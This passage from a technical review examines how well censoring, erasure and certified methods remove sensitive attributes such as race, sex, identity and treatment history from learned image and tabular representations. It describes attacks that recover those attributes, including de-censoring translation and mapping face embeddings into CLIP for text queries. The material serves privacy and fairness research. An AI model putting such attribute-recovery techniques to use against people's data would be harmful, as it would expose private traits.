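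Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier layers open to reuse. After the strongest adversarial censoring of the last layer, a network built on the third convolutional layer still identified people 5.6 points more accurately than one trained from scratch. Censoring that convolutional layer directly at the same strength cut gender accuracy by 45 points. At half the strength, gender accuracy fell by only 0.6 points and reuse gave an advantage of at most 1.5 points, so careful tuning could achieve more than the main conclusion suggests.

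### De-censoring

An attacker who predicts an attribute poorly from a censored representation may do better after translating it. Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring procedure assumes that the attacker has some photographs labelled with the attribute and can run the encoder on them. The attacker first trains an auxiliary network to predict the attribute directly from those photographs. The attacker then trains a second, small network to translate each censored vector into an approximation of the auxiliary network's vector for the same photograph, by reducing the squared distance between them. A classifier predicts the attribute from the translated vectors.

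| Attribute | Adversarial: direct attack | Adversarial: de-censored | Information-theoretic: direct attack | Information-theoretic: de-censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 53.3% | 59.4% | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Identity | 30.2% | 40.4% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Type of scene | 12.6% | 19.7% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

For race, the translation recovered 6.1 of the 8.9 points that adversarial censoring had removed. Song and Shmatikov report a gain of 12.24 points for identity, but the accuracies in their tables differ by 10.14. Information-theoretic censoring was more resistant to the translation, and they attribute this to the β term, which discards information about the photograph as well as the attribute.

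Translating a vector adds no information about the attribute but gives the attacker a better target to learn from. For identity, the attack recovered more from de-censored vectors (40.4%) than a direct attack did from uncensored ones (33.7%), which shows how much the direct attack had missed. The uncensored representations probably also leaked more than the first table suggests.

### Attributes missing from the training data

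Every censoring method Song and Shmatikov knew of requires a list of attributes and training photographs in which those attributes vary. To show why this matters, they trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and applied them to photographs of White, Black, Asian and Indian people. Attackers predicted race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as for the classifier trained on all races.

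An adversary could not have prevented this. If everyone in the training data belongs to one race, the adversary can predict race correctly every time without using h, so the encoder cannot make it fail. Song and Shmatikov say that no known technique can censor such an attribute, but the β term in their objective does not target a specific attribute. They did not run the obvious test, which would have been to repeat the one-race experiment with a large β.

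In theory, an objective that keeps only task information can limit the leakage of attributes no one named. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives the usual definitions. A representation h is sufficient if the photograph x adds nothing to what h already reveals about the task label y, so that I(x;y|h) = 0, and it is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation. A gender classifier could come close to meeting both conditions by releasing only its answer, a single bit. Since I(h;Z) ≤ I(h;x), the answer then carries at most one bit about any attribute Z, named or not. If race is unrelated to gender, the answer reveals nothing about race except through the classifier's mistakes. *Variational Leakage* (2021) studies how the amount of information in h relates to the leakage of an attribute unknown in advance.

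The approach fails when the task and the attribute are related. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) therefore also requires h to be independent of the attribute, which means someone must name the attribute again.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, proved a more general limit. They call whatever the task label itself reveals fundamental leakage, which no useful representation can avoid. In their face data, for instance, the label "attractive" correlates with gender, so a service that predicts attractiveness gives away something about gender however it works. They then limit conditional leakage for every possible attribute at once, by comparing an attacker who sees both h and y with one who sees only y:

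log₂ [ accuracy from h and y / accuracy from y alone ] ≤ γ

They measure usefulness in the same way, as the logarithm of the ratio between the accuracy of predicting the task label from h and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. By the theorem, usefulness cannot exceed γ if every label is possible for every photograph. This assumption is realistic for subjective labels such as "smiling", on which annotators disagree. The assumption fails if the photograph always determines the label, and releasing the label alone then gives γ = 0.

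The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that the attribute is race. Suppose the network's only input is whether the corners of a person's mouth are raised, and h records this. Annotators labelled ten of 20 people as smiling, nine of them with raised corners, and the other ten as not smiling, one of them with raised corners. h then predicts the label with 90% accuracy, which is 1.8 times the chance level of 50%. An attacker trying to identify which of the 20 people the input came from has a 10% chance of success with the label alone and a 20% chance with both the label and h. The leak is therefore a factor of 2, larger than the usefulness of 1.8. But if mouth corners are unrelated to race, h gives the attacker no information about race.

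The attributes that leaked in Stadler and colleagues' experiments were less harmless. They trained networks on about 13,000 face photographs for 12 different tasks. Each time, at least one other attribute leaked more than the task gained, by the measures above. For example, the network that learned to recognise smiles helped an attacker tell who was white. When they used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most, it leaked less, but another attribute then exceeded the limit. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. They tested ordinary training and two forms of censoring. None of these tries to keep only task information, so the only evidence against that objective is the theorem.

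### Attributes in general-purpose image embeddings

Many developers no longer train an encoder for one task. Instead, they reuse vectors from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, for search, classification and other purposes. The provider of such a model cannot release only the answer to one question, because nobody knows in advance which questions users will ask.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 of these models without changing them, including several versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors recovered gender with about 99.9% accuracy for most of the models, on photographs of people who were not in the classifiers' training data. For ethnicity, in four groups, the best result was 95.8%, from a small version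 of DeepSeek-VL2, compared with 76% for always guessing the largest group. The averaged vectors from SAM, a model trained to outline objects, were an exception. They gave no better than that 76% for ethnicity, although one linear classifier still recovered gender from them about 86% of the time. The task a model is trained on therefore affects how well these attributes can be recovered. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) found that older networks trained to classify objects separated faces by age more clearly than by race or gender.

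Representations of medical images also reveal personal attributes, even when the model was trained on other kinds of pictures. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that a linear classifier could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.98 and race with 0.76 from the chest X-ray vectors of DINOv2, a general image model trained without labels. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), balanced accuracy for sex, which averages the accuracies for women and men, ranged from 68% to 95% across five models. Plotting the vectors is a poor substitute for such tests. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found no clear grouping by sensitive attribute in two-dimensional plots of vectors that did encode those attributes.

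An attacker may not even need attribute labels. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) started with face recognition models, which had been trained only to tell people apart. They ran the same photographs through one of these models and through a model such as CLIP, then fitted a linear map from the face model's vectors to the other model's. The fit minimises squared distance, as de-censoring does, but it uses no attribute labels and takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. CLIP places images and text in one space, so anyone with the map can search a gallery of face vectors by typing "an old person" or "a photo of a man".

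They tried nine such queries about gender, age and ethnicity and scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when every matching face ranks above every non-matching face. With CLIP, mapped vectors from the best face model scored 0.765, almost the same as CLIP's own vectors for the photographs (0.767), while a random map scored 0.289. The defender in Song and Shmatikov's experiments had to name and label each attribute in advance, but this attacker can think of one later and type it in.

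Identity is harder to read from general models than gender is. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), who work for the identity-verification company Persona, set a threshold at which only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people should pass as the same person. On celebrity photographs, linear attackers using CLIP matched 16% to 20% of the pairs that did show the same person, compared with about 94% for dedicated face recognition models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 stayed below 7%. The threshold makes a large difference. When Sony and colleagues allowed one false match in 100 on a different collection, CLIP models matched 84% to 92% of the true pairs without being trained to match faces.

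George and colleagues also averaged each person's vectors and projected out the 192 or 256 directions in which these averages varied most. They describe the remaining linear access to identity as near chance, but for CLIP on the celebrity photographs, attackers still matched 12% to 15% of true pairs, compared with about 0.01% expected by chance at that threshold.

Features protected against one kind of attack can still reveal ordinary attributes almost as well as before. *TrustCLIP* (2026) modifies CLIP's features to stop attackers rebuilding the original picture from them. A face detector found a face in 70.2% of the pictures rebuilt from ordinary CLIP features and in 19.8% of those rebuilt from the modified ones. A linear classifier still predicted hair colour from the modified features with 89.9% accuracy, down from 91.4%.

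## Sex and race in tabular records, and the claim that removal is impossible

Tabular records, such as census returns and loan applications, have one row per person and one column per feature. An organisation that holds such records may want to share them without revealing anyone's sex or race. In the arrangement Zemel and colleagues describe, a trusted party that knows the attribute encodes the records, and outside users train their own models on the representations. Cerrato and colleagues consider this kind of sharing the only advantage still unique to fair representations. A company that only wants fair decisions from its own model can use methods that are easier to understand.

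The arrangement depends on the encoder removing the attribute, but Cerrato and colleagues argued in 2024 that a large class of neural networks cannot remove any information about it.

### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective, or one-to-one, if different inputs always give different outputs. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to each of the resulting numbers. Common activations such as tanh and the sigmoid are injective. The theorem concerns deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same input. If every layer is one-to-one, the representation h at any layer carries as much information about the attribute Z as the original record x:

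I(h;Z) = I(x;Z)

The proof has four steps, with H again standing for entropy:

1. A one-to-one function merely relabels the records, so H(h) = H(x).
2. The same is true of records paired with the attribute, so H(h,Z) = H(x,Z).
3. Subtracting H(Z) from both sides gives the uncertainty that remains once Z is known, so H(h|Z) = H(x|Z).
4. Mutual information is the difference between the entropies in steps 1 and 3, I(h;Z) = H(h) − H(h|Z), so it is the same for h and x.

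Step 1 works only for discrete data, because stretching a continuous variable changes its entropy. The conclusion still holds for continuous data, because anyone who knows the network could in principle recompute x from h. The data-processing inequality then applies in both directions, so x and h carry the same amount of information about Z.

### Layers that are not one-to-one

The proof is sound if the layers really are one-to-one. Cerrato and colleagues state that an injective activation guarantees this even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. On a continuous space that is false, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always sends some different inputs to the same output. Suppose a record consists of two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and Z is the sign of x₁. A layer could compute

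h = tanh(0·x₁ + 1·x₂)

This layer is deterministic and has an injective activation. The record determines Z completely, yet h carries no information about Z. Even if training left a weight of 0.01 on x₁ instead of exactly 0, the best possible attacker would guess Z with only 50.3% accuracy.

For discrete data, the claim is nearly right. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), on which the theorem builds, shows that networks with injective activations preserve all information about discrete inputs for almost all choices of weights. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) also describes such networks as almost surely injective for a large selection of weights. If x₁ and x₂ can only be 1 or −1, a weight of 0.01 on x₁ gives four different values of h, so h still determines Z. For example, h is 0.766 for the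 record (1, 1) and 0.757 for (−1, 1).

In this discrete example, I(h;Z) stays at 1 bit when the weight shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, and falls to 0 only when the weight is exactly 0. Cerrato and colleagues point out that a quantity that changes only in jumps is difficult to minimise by gradient descent, which needs a slope to follow.

The theorem also does not hold under rounding. To one decimal place, 0.766 and 0.757 both become 0.8, and the information about Z disappears. Computers already round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a sigmoid returns exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge this exception and several others, including networks that add random noise, quantise their outputs (restrict each to a few allowed values), or use ReLU, a popular activation that turns every negative number into 0.

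Even when information survives, an attacker may be unable to use it. If every record in a dataset is unique, the record identifies the person's race just as a random serial number would. I(x;Z), calculated on that dataset, is then at its maximum even if race is unrelated to the features. A one-to-one layer preserves this information, but an attacker can't use it to predict the race of anyone outside the dataset.

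### An automated search for attackers

Cerrato and colleagues tested eight erasure methods on six datasets to find out what attackers could extract in practice. The attribute to be removed was sex in the Adult census records and in German credit records, ethnicity in the COMPAS records of people arrested in the United States, age in a bank's marketing data, and race in separate census datasets from Alaska and Hawaii. The researchers chose these two states because complex models predicted race there much better than linear ones did, which suggested that removal would be difficult.

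Each method minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − γ) L(task) + γ L(fairness)

The second loss penalises traces of the attribute. The researchers randomly split each dataset 15 times, tried 100 configurations of each method on every split, and retrained the best one with γ set from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This took about 225,000 model fits.

They then passed each representation to MLJAR, an automated machine-learning program that searches for the best combination of classifier type, preprocessing steps and settings. This took about 110,000 fits, roughly 14 per representation. Earlier papers had often tried only a few classifiers and had not always reported their settings, so their results were hard to compare.

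| Method | How it tries to hide the attribute | Attackers at high γ |
|---|---|---|
| DebiasClassifier | Gradient reversal against an adversary | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Collects the attribute in one coordinate and sets it to zero | Often well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Penalises a distance between the groups' representations | Often well above chance |
| LFR | Describes people by their closeness to prototypes (Zemel and colleagues) | Often well above chance |
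| BinaryMI | Uses units that are randomly 0 or 1 and penalises mutual information | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Replaces BinaryMI's random units with quantised ones | Near chance |
| VFAE | Adds noise and penalises a distance between the groups | Near chance |
| ICVAE | Adds noise and penalises a bound on mutual information (Moyer and colleagues) | Near chance |

Cerrato and colleagues present the attackers' scores as graphs and describe the leaks as "well above random guess" at many or all values of γ. The four methods that succeeded all use noise or quantisation. DetBinaryMI uses no noise, so quantisation alone was apparently enough.

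A classifier could make fair decisions even when its representations still encoded the sensitive attribute. On COMPAS, the DebiasClassifier offered the best combination of accuracy and equal treatment, but its representations still contained information about ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when the task label and the attribute are correlated, a weak final classifier will look fair because it predicts the label badly.

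They also say the results confirm the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain all of the leaks. NVP leaked even though it sets a coordinate to zero and so is not one-to-one. A version of the DebiasClassifier with ReLU also leaked, at roughly the same level for every γ. The tuning may partly explain the leaks, because the researchers chose each method's configuration for its task accuracy at γ = 0 and never looked for the one that removed the attribute best.

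The successes also call for caution, because the four methods approached chance only at higher values of γ, where the task counts for less. At γ = 1 the task doesn't count at all, and a representation containing no information about anyone would pass the test.

### Limits on every possible attacker

An automated search tries many attackers, but a user could still build a better one. HSIC-based erasure lowers an estimate of dependence but guarantees no limit on what attackers can recover. Certified methods calculate a limit that applies to all attackers. This limit depends on the statistical distance Δ between the groups, the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one region of representation space. No decision rule based on h can favour one group by more than Δ, and with groups of equal size, no attacker's accuracy can exceed (1 + Δ)/2.

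The best attacker checks how common a given h is in each group and guesses the group where it is more common. With most neural networks, nobody can calculate these frequencies, because many different records may lead to the same h. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, solved this problem by giving each group its own invertible encoder, called a normalizing flow. Suppose men's scores on a test are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and women's with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The two encoders could be:

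h = (x − 60)/10 for men

h = (x − 50)/5 for women

Each encoder is one-to-one, but h has a standard normal distribution in both groups, so Δ is 0. An attacker who sees h = 1 cannot tell whether it belongs to a man who scored 70 or a woman who scored 55. The injectivity theorem doesn't apply, because the two encoders together send different people to the same h. But the trusted party has to know each person's sex to choose the encoder, even for people who join the database later. The users' models will also treat that man and that woman identically, whether or not their scores mean the same thing.

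For categorical records, the best encoder ranks record types by frequency within each group and matches them rank by rank. If three types make up 50%, 30% and 20% of women's records but 20%, 45% and 35% of men's, Δ is 0.30. Matching the most common type among women with the most common among men, and so on down the ranks, lowers Δ to 0.05. This can pair people with very different task labels, so the method can instead match only records with the same predicted label, which preserves more accuracy but hides group membership less well.

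The guarantee assumes that the trusted party knows how records are distributed in each group. If its estimates are slightly wrong, the true Δ can be slightly larger than the calculated one, and Balunović and colleagues concede that the size of this error is often impossible to compute. In their experiments, the calculated limits held against trained attackers. They compared their method with three adversarial ones on the Adult records, where the attribute was sex.

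| Method | Task accuracy | Attacker of the type used in training | Other attackers | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | – |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | – |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | – |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL seemed to hide the attribute perfectly from the type of attacker it was trained against, but simple preprocessing of the representations raised the attacker's accuracy to 85.2%. LAFTR was trained against a network with only eight hidden units, and a larger network recovered much more information about the attribute.

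The certified method's task accuracy on Adult was less than two percentage points below the other methods'. The loss was much greater on the Crime dataset, where reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%. Even at 0.23, the limit on an attacker's accuracy was 61.5%.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoided estimating distributions by using a decision tree as the encoder. The tree applies a series of tests to assign each record to one of k cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same representation. Training favours tests that put people with the same task label together but keep the two groups mixed. In an example with six cells, one cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

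An attacker can learn nothing about a person except their cell, so finding the best attack is a matter of counting. Suppose three cells contain 40%, 30% and 30% of women, and 20%, 30% and 50% of men. The best attacker guesses "woman" in the first cell, "man" in the third, and either in the second. With equal groups, its accuracy is

½ (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.50) = 60%

and no classifier can give the two groups favourable decisions at rates more than 20 points apart. Because the true shares are unknown, FARE estimates them from a sample and adds margins of error, which yields a limit that holds with 95% confidence. The only assumption is that the sample consists of independent draws from the population. The limit needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the type of attacker.

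On health records with age as the attribute, a classifier trained on one FARE representation reached 79.3% accuracy on the task, and its favourable-decision rates differed by 26.2 points between the groups. The certificate's upper limit for this gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them designed to be as unfair as possible, and none exceeded that limit. But a gap of 39.1 points would still let an attacker identify the age group correctly almost 70% of the time when the groups are the same size, so the certificate limits the leak without guaranteeing that it is small.

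The best accuracy with FARE was at most 1.5 points lower than with the original records. When the researchers reused representations to predict other medical conditions, the certificates ranged from 48 to 73 points, while the classifiers' measured gaps were at most 20. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a certificate must cover the worst possible classifier as well as the one a user trains.

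In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Their method, FRG, trains an encoder and then an attacker on one part of the data and tests the attacker on the rest. It releases the encoder only if a confidence limit on the gap is small enough, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With the acceptable risk set at 10%, FRG stayed within the chosen gap in at least 90% of 20 training runs. FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap the researchers wanted.

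FRG's tighter limits depend on a stronger assumption, that the attacker it trains is the best possible one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the trained attacker is only an approximation. If a better attacker exists, the true gap may exceed the limit, which is what certificates were supposed to rule out.

Every certificate also applies only to the population the sample came from. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that nobody can guarantee a representation's fairness without access to the distribution of the data it will be used on. In university admissions, for example, that distribution may change between universities, programmes and academic years. A trusted party that releases an encoder for future records would have to keep checking it.

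### Accuracy when base rates differ

Even a perfect eraser may make predictions worse. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that depends on the groups' base rates, which are the shares of each group with a positive task label. If a classifier gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

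error(A) + error(B) ≥ |base rate(A) − base rate(B)|

The nurse-and-surgeon calculation is an example of this rule. To see why the rule holds, suppose 30% of group A and 50% of group B repay a loan, and a classifier predicts repayment for the same share r of each group. It must misclassify at least |r − 30%| of group A and at least |r − 50%| of group B. These two error rates add up to at least 20%, whatever r is.

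| Predicted rate in both groups | Minimum error in A | Minimum error in B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |

At least one group therefore has an error rate of 10% or more. If the groups are equal in size, overall accuracy cannot exceed 90%. If group A makes up 90% of the population, a classifier that predicts repayment for 30% of each group could be 98% accurate overall, but all of its errors would be in group B.

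Allowing the groups' rates of positive predictions to differ lowers the minimum sum of the two errors by the size of the difference allowed. If the groups are equal in size and the best attacker is 55% accurate, the rates can differ by up to 10 points, so the two errors must add up to at least 10% instead of 20%.

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on the Adult records, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. With exact parity, the error rates for men and women would add up to at least 19.7%.

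| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The sum was 27.5% before any debiasing, so the theorem alone did not require the network to become less accurate. Debiasing removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only 0.4.

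The theorem limits how closely predictions can match the recorded labels. If those labels reflect past discrimination, as a recruiter's invitations might, some of the predictions counted as errors may actually correct it. The theorem also applies only when the goal is equal rates of positive predictions across groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses an alternative goal, equal error rates, which a perfect predictor meets even when base rates differ.

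## Treatment history in shared chest X-ray embeddings

Hospitals can share embeddings of X-rays instead of the images, which saves storage and computing time. A diagnosis is often correlated with a patient's age, race or past treatment, so removing all information about any of these from the embeddings would also remove some information about the diagnosis.

### Race in X-rays

Concern about attributes in medical images grew after Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from datasets they had not been trained on. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell race from such images. The networks could still predict it after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not recognize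 them as X-rays. In most cases, the networks could also predict race from only one ninth of the image.

The researchers checked whether the networks were only recognising diseases that are more common in one group. Predicting race from the diagnostic labels alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, and combining age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.95. Most of the information about race in these images is therefore conditional leakage, meaning information beyond what the diagnosis provides.

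Gichoya and colleagues warned that removing racial information from medical images could be impossible, because they could not trace it to any part or feature of the image. The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well to other institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

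### What a diagnosis gives away

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, Haijun He and colleagues chose an attribute much more closely tied to the diagnosis. In their scenario, a hospital shares embeddings so that others can train classifiers to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain air from around the lung, because the tube reveals an invasive treatment. The task label W is the diagnosis, and the attribute Z is the presence of a tube.

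The researchers used 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts had outlined collapsed lungs and chest tubes.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube without seeing the embedding. The researchers call this imputation. Its strength depends on the difference between the two percentages:

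β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.77

The highest AUROC that an attacker can reach from the diagnosis alone is the imputation ceiling:

½ + |β|/2 = 0.886

Imputation is the same thing as the fundamental leakage of Stadler and colleagues, so no useful embedding can avoid it.

Conditional leakage is whatever the embedding h adds to this guess. The researchers measure it by comparing tube images only with no-tube images that have the same diagnosis. If h adds nothing, it gives an attacker no more information about the tube than the diagnosis does, so no attack can score above the ceiling of 0.886. A higher score would therefore prove conditional leakage, but a lower score would not rule it out, because the two images have different diagnoses in about four fifths of the pairs that make up the overall AUROC. An attacker that ranks those pairs badly can have a modest overall score and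 still do well among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Two kinds of guardedness in conflict

LEACE guards an attribute against linear predictors by giving its two groups the same average embedding. The hospital could require this equality across all patients:

μ(tube) = μ(no tube)

The requirement could instead apply separately to patients with and without a pneumothorax, which would remove linear conditional leakage. The researchers prove that if W and Z are associated, no release can meet both requirements and still let a linear classifier learn the diagnosis.

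The proof is short. Suppose that the averages are equal within each diagnosis. The average embedding then depends only on the diagnosis, and can be written m₁ for patients with a pneumothorax and m₀ for the others. The average over all tube images is 0.88m₁ + 0.12m₀, and the average over all other images is 0.11m₁ + 0.89m₀. The difference between them is

μ(tube) − μ(no tube) = β(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if β is zero or m₁ equals m₀. In the second case, no linear predictor of the diagnosis does better than a constant guess.

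In a hypothetical example, a hospital requires a score to have the same average for images with and without a tube, across all patients. Before erasure, the score is 1 for every image with a pneumothorax and 0 for every other image, so it contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. It averages 0.88 for tube images and 0.11 for the rest. Subtracting 0.77 from the score of every tube image makes the averages equal.

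| Image | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| No pneumothorax, no tube | 0 | 0 |

The new score perfectly separates tube from no-tube images within each diagnosis, although the old score could not separate them at all. The new score is also worse at detecting collapsed lungs, because treated ones score almost as low as healthy lungs.

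A stronger eraser would not resolve the conflict. The researchers prove that if the diagnosis (W) and the tube (Z) are associated, and h is fully independent of the tube but still carries information about the diagnosis, then anyone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from h. This applies to any method that aims for full independence, including Obliviator and the encoder–decoder of Simai and colleagues.

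Full independence can fail in this way even when W and Z are unrelated. Let each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and let h be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ:

h = W ⊕ Z

Half of the patients with a tube have h = 0 and half have h = 1, and the same is true of patients without one, so h alone gives no information about Z. But someone who knows that W = 1 and sees h = 1 can conclude that Z = 0. No hospital would release this h, because h alone gives no information about the diagnosis either. This kind of leak is still a realistic danger, because recipients usually get the diagnoses along with the embeddings they train on.

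### Erasing within each diagnosis

The researchers propose to give up equal averages across all patients and require them within each diagnosis. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes the covariance between the embedding and the tube label separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax:

c₁ = Cov(h, Z | W = 1) and c₀ = Cov(h, Z | W = 0)

It then applies the LEACE formula to remove both directions, whereas ordinary LEACE removes a single direction computed from all patients together. The difference between the diagnoses remains, except where it overlaps with the removed directions. The hospital needs images labelled for both pneumothorax and chest tubes to fit the eraser, but it can then apply the same edit to every embedding without knowing either label.

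The researchers tested both erasers on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained the attackers on a second, and tested the attackers on a third. Each attack used whichever of a logistic regression and a small neural network did better on validation data. For the attacks within diagnoses, the attacker also received the true diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

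| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack on the embeddings still scored 0.771 within diagnoses, with a 95% interval of 0.744 to 0.797. Attackers trained on shuffled tube labels rarely scored above 0.578. The embeddings would nevertheless have passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, but LEACE guarantees that result. The overall attack scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone.

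Within diagnoses, attacks score almost the same on TC-LEACE and LEACE. The overall attack scores higher on TC-LEACE (0.857 against 0.804) because TC-LEACE leaves in place the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway. Comparing only the overall attacks would also make TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE.

Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE protects the patients well. Each removed little more than a quarter of the attack's above-chance score within diagnoses. The advantage of TC-LEACE is that a linear classifier for pneumothorax loses 0.042, compared with 0.176 after LEACE. Recipients who can train a small neural network gain almost nothing from using TC-LEACE instead, because such a network still detected pneumothorax after LEACE with an AUROC of 0.897.

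Most of the linear classifier's loss under LEACE came from pairs in which only one of the two images shows a tube, as the invented score suggests. The researchers derived a formula for this effect. It assumes that the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that it separates the diagnoses equally well with and without a tube. If that separation gives an AUROC of Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the AUROC for treated collapsed lungs against images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube becomes

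Φ((1 − β)t)

With β = 0.77, an AUROC of 0.89 would fall to 0.61, which matches the measured value after LEACE. The measured AUROC was 0.95 before erasure and 0.89 after TC-LEACE. The predicted AUROC loss from all pairs with one tube was 0.146, somewhat higher than the measured loss of 0.128.

The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 before erasure was higher than the 0.89 for untreated collapsed lungs, probably because it used the tube as a sign of disease. The tube can't help find patients who haven't been treated yet, so some of the performance that TC-LEACE preserves may have little medical value. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on untreated collapsed lungs, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.81.

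The researchers also fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that the hospital would release. This removes the error from applying an eraser to new patients, so any remaining linear leak is the one that the theorem predicts. After LEACE, a linear attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance. The neural network's score within diagnoses was 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. The linear leak that the theorem predicts was small in this case, and nonlinear information was the larger problem.

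The pattern was similar with two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, but all the medical evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels. Only 170 images, or 34 in each test set, show a tube without a pneumothorax, yet pairs involving them make up slightly more than half of the score within diagnoses. The researchers had explored the data before fixing their hypotheses. They did not test a nonlinear eraser that works within diagnoses. They suggest access restrictions and data use agreements for hospitals that expect nonlinear attacks.

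### A defence that added information

One existing defence made the leak worse. It uses linear regression to predict each coordinate of a chest X-ray embedding from the attribute, then subtracts the prediction. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), which describes the method, however, reports that it lowered the AUROC for predicting sex from the embeddings from 0.979 to 0.507.

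When *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applied this method to chest tubes, the tubes became easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

| Encoder | No erasure | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

For an attribute with two values, the regression shifts all tube images by the same vector relative to all other images, as in the invented score. Most tube images show a collapsed lung, so this vector contains much of the difference between the diagnoses. If two patients have the same diagnosis and similar embeddings but only one has a tube, the edit can move their embeddings far apart. The data-processing inequality does not rule out the edit adding tube status to the embedding, because the edit uses each patient's tube status as an input.

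### Weaker associations in face photographs

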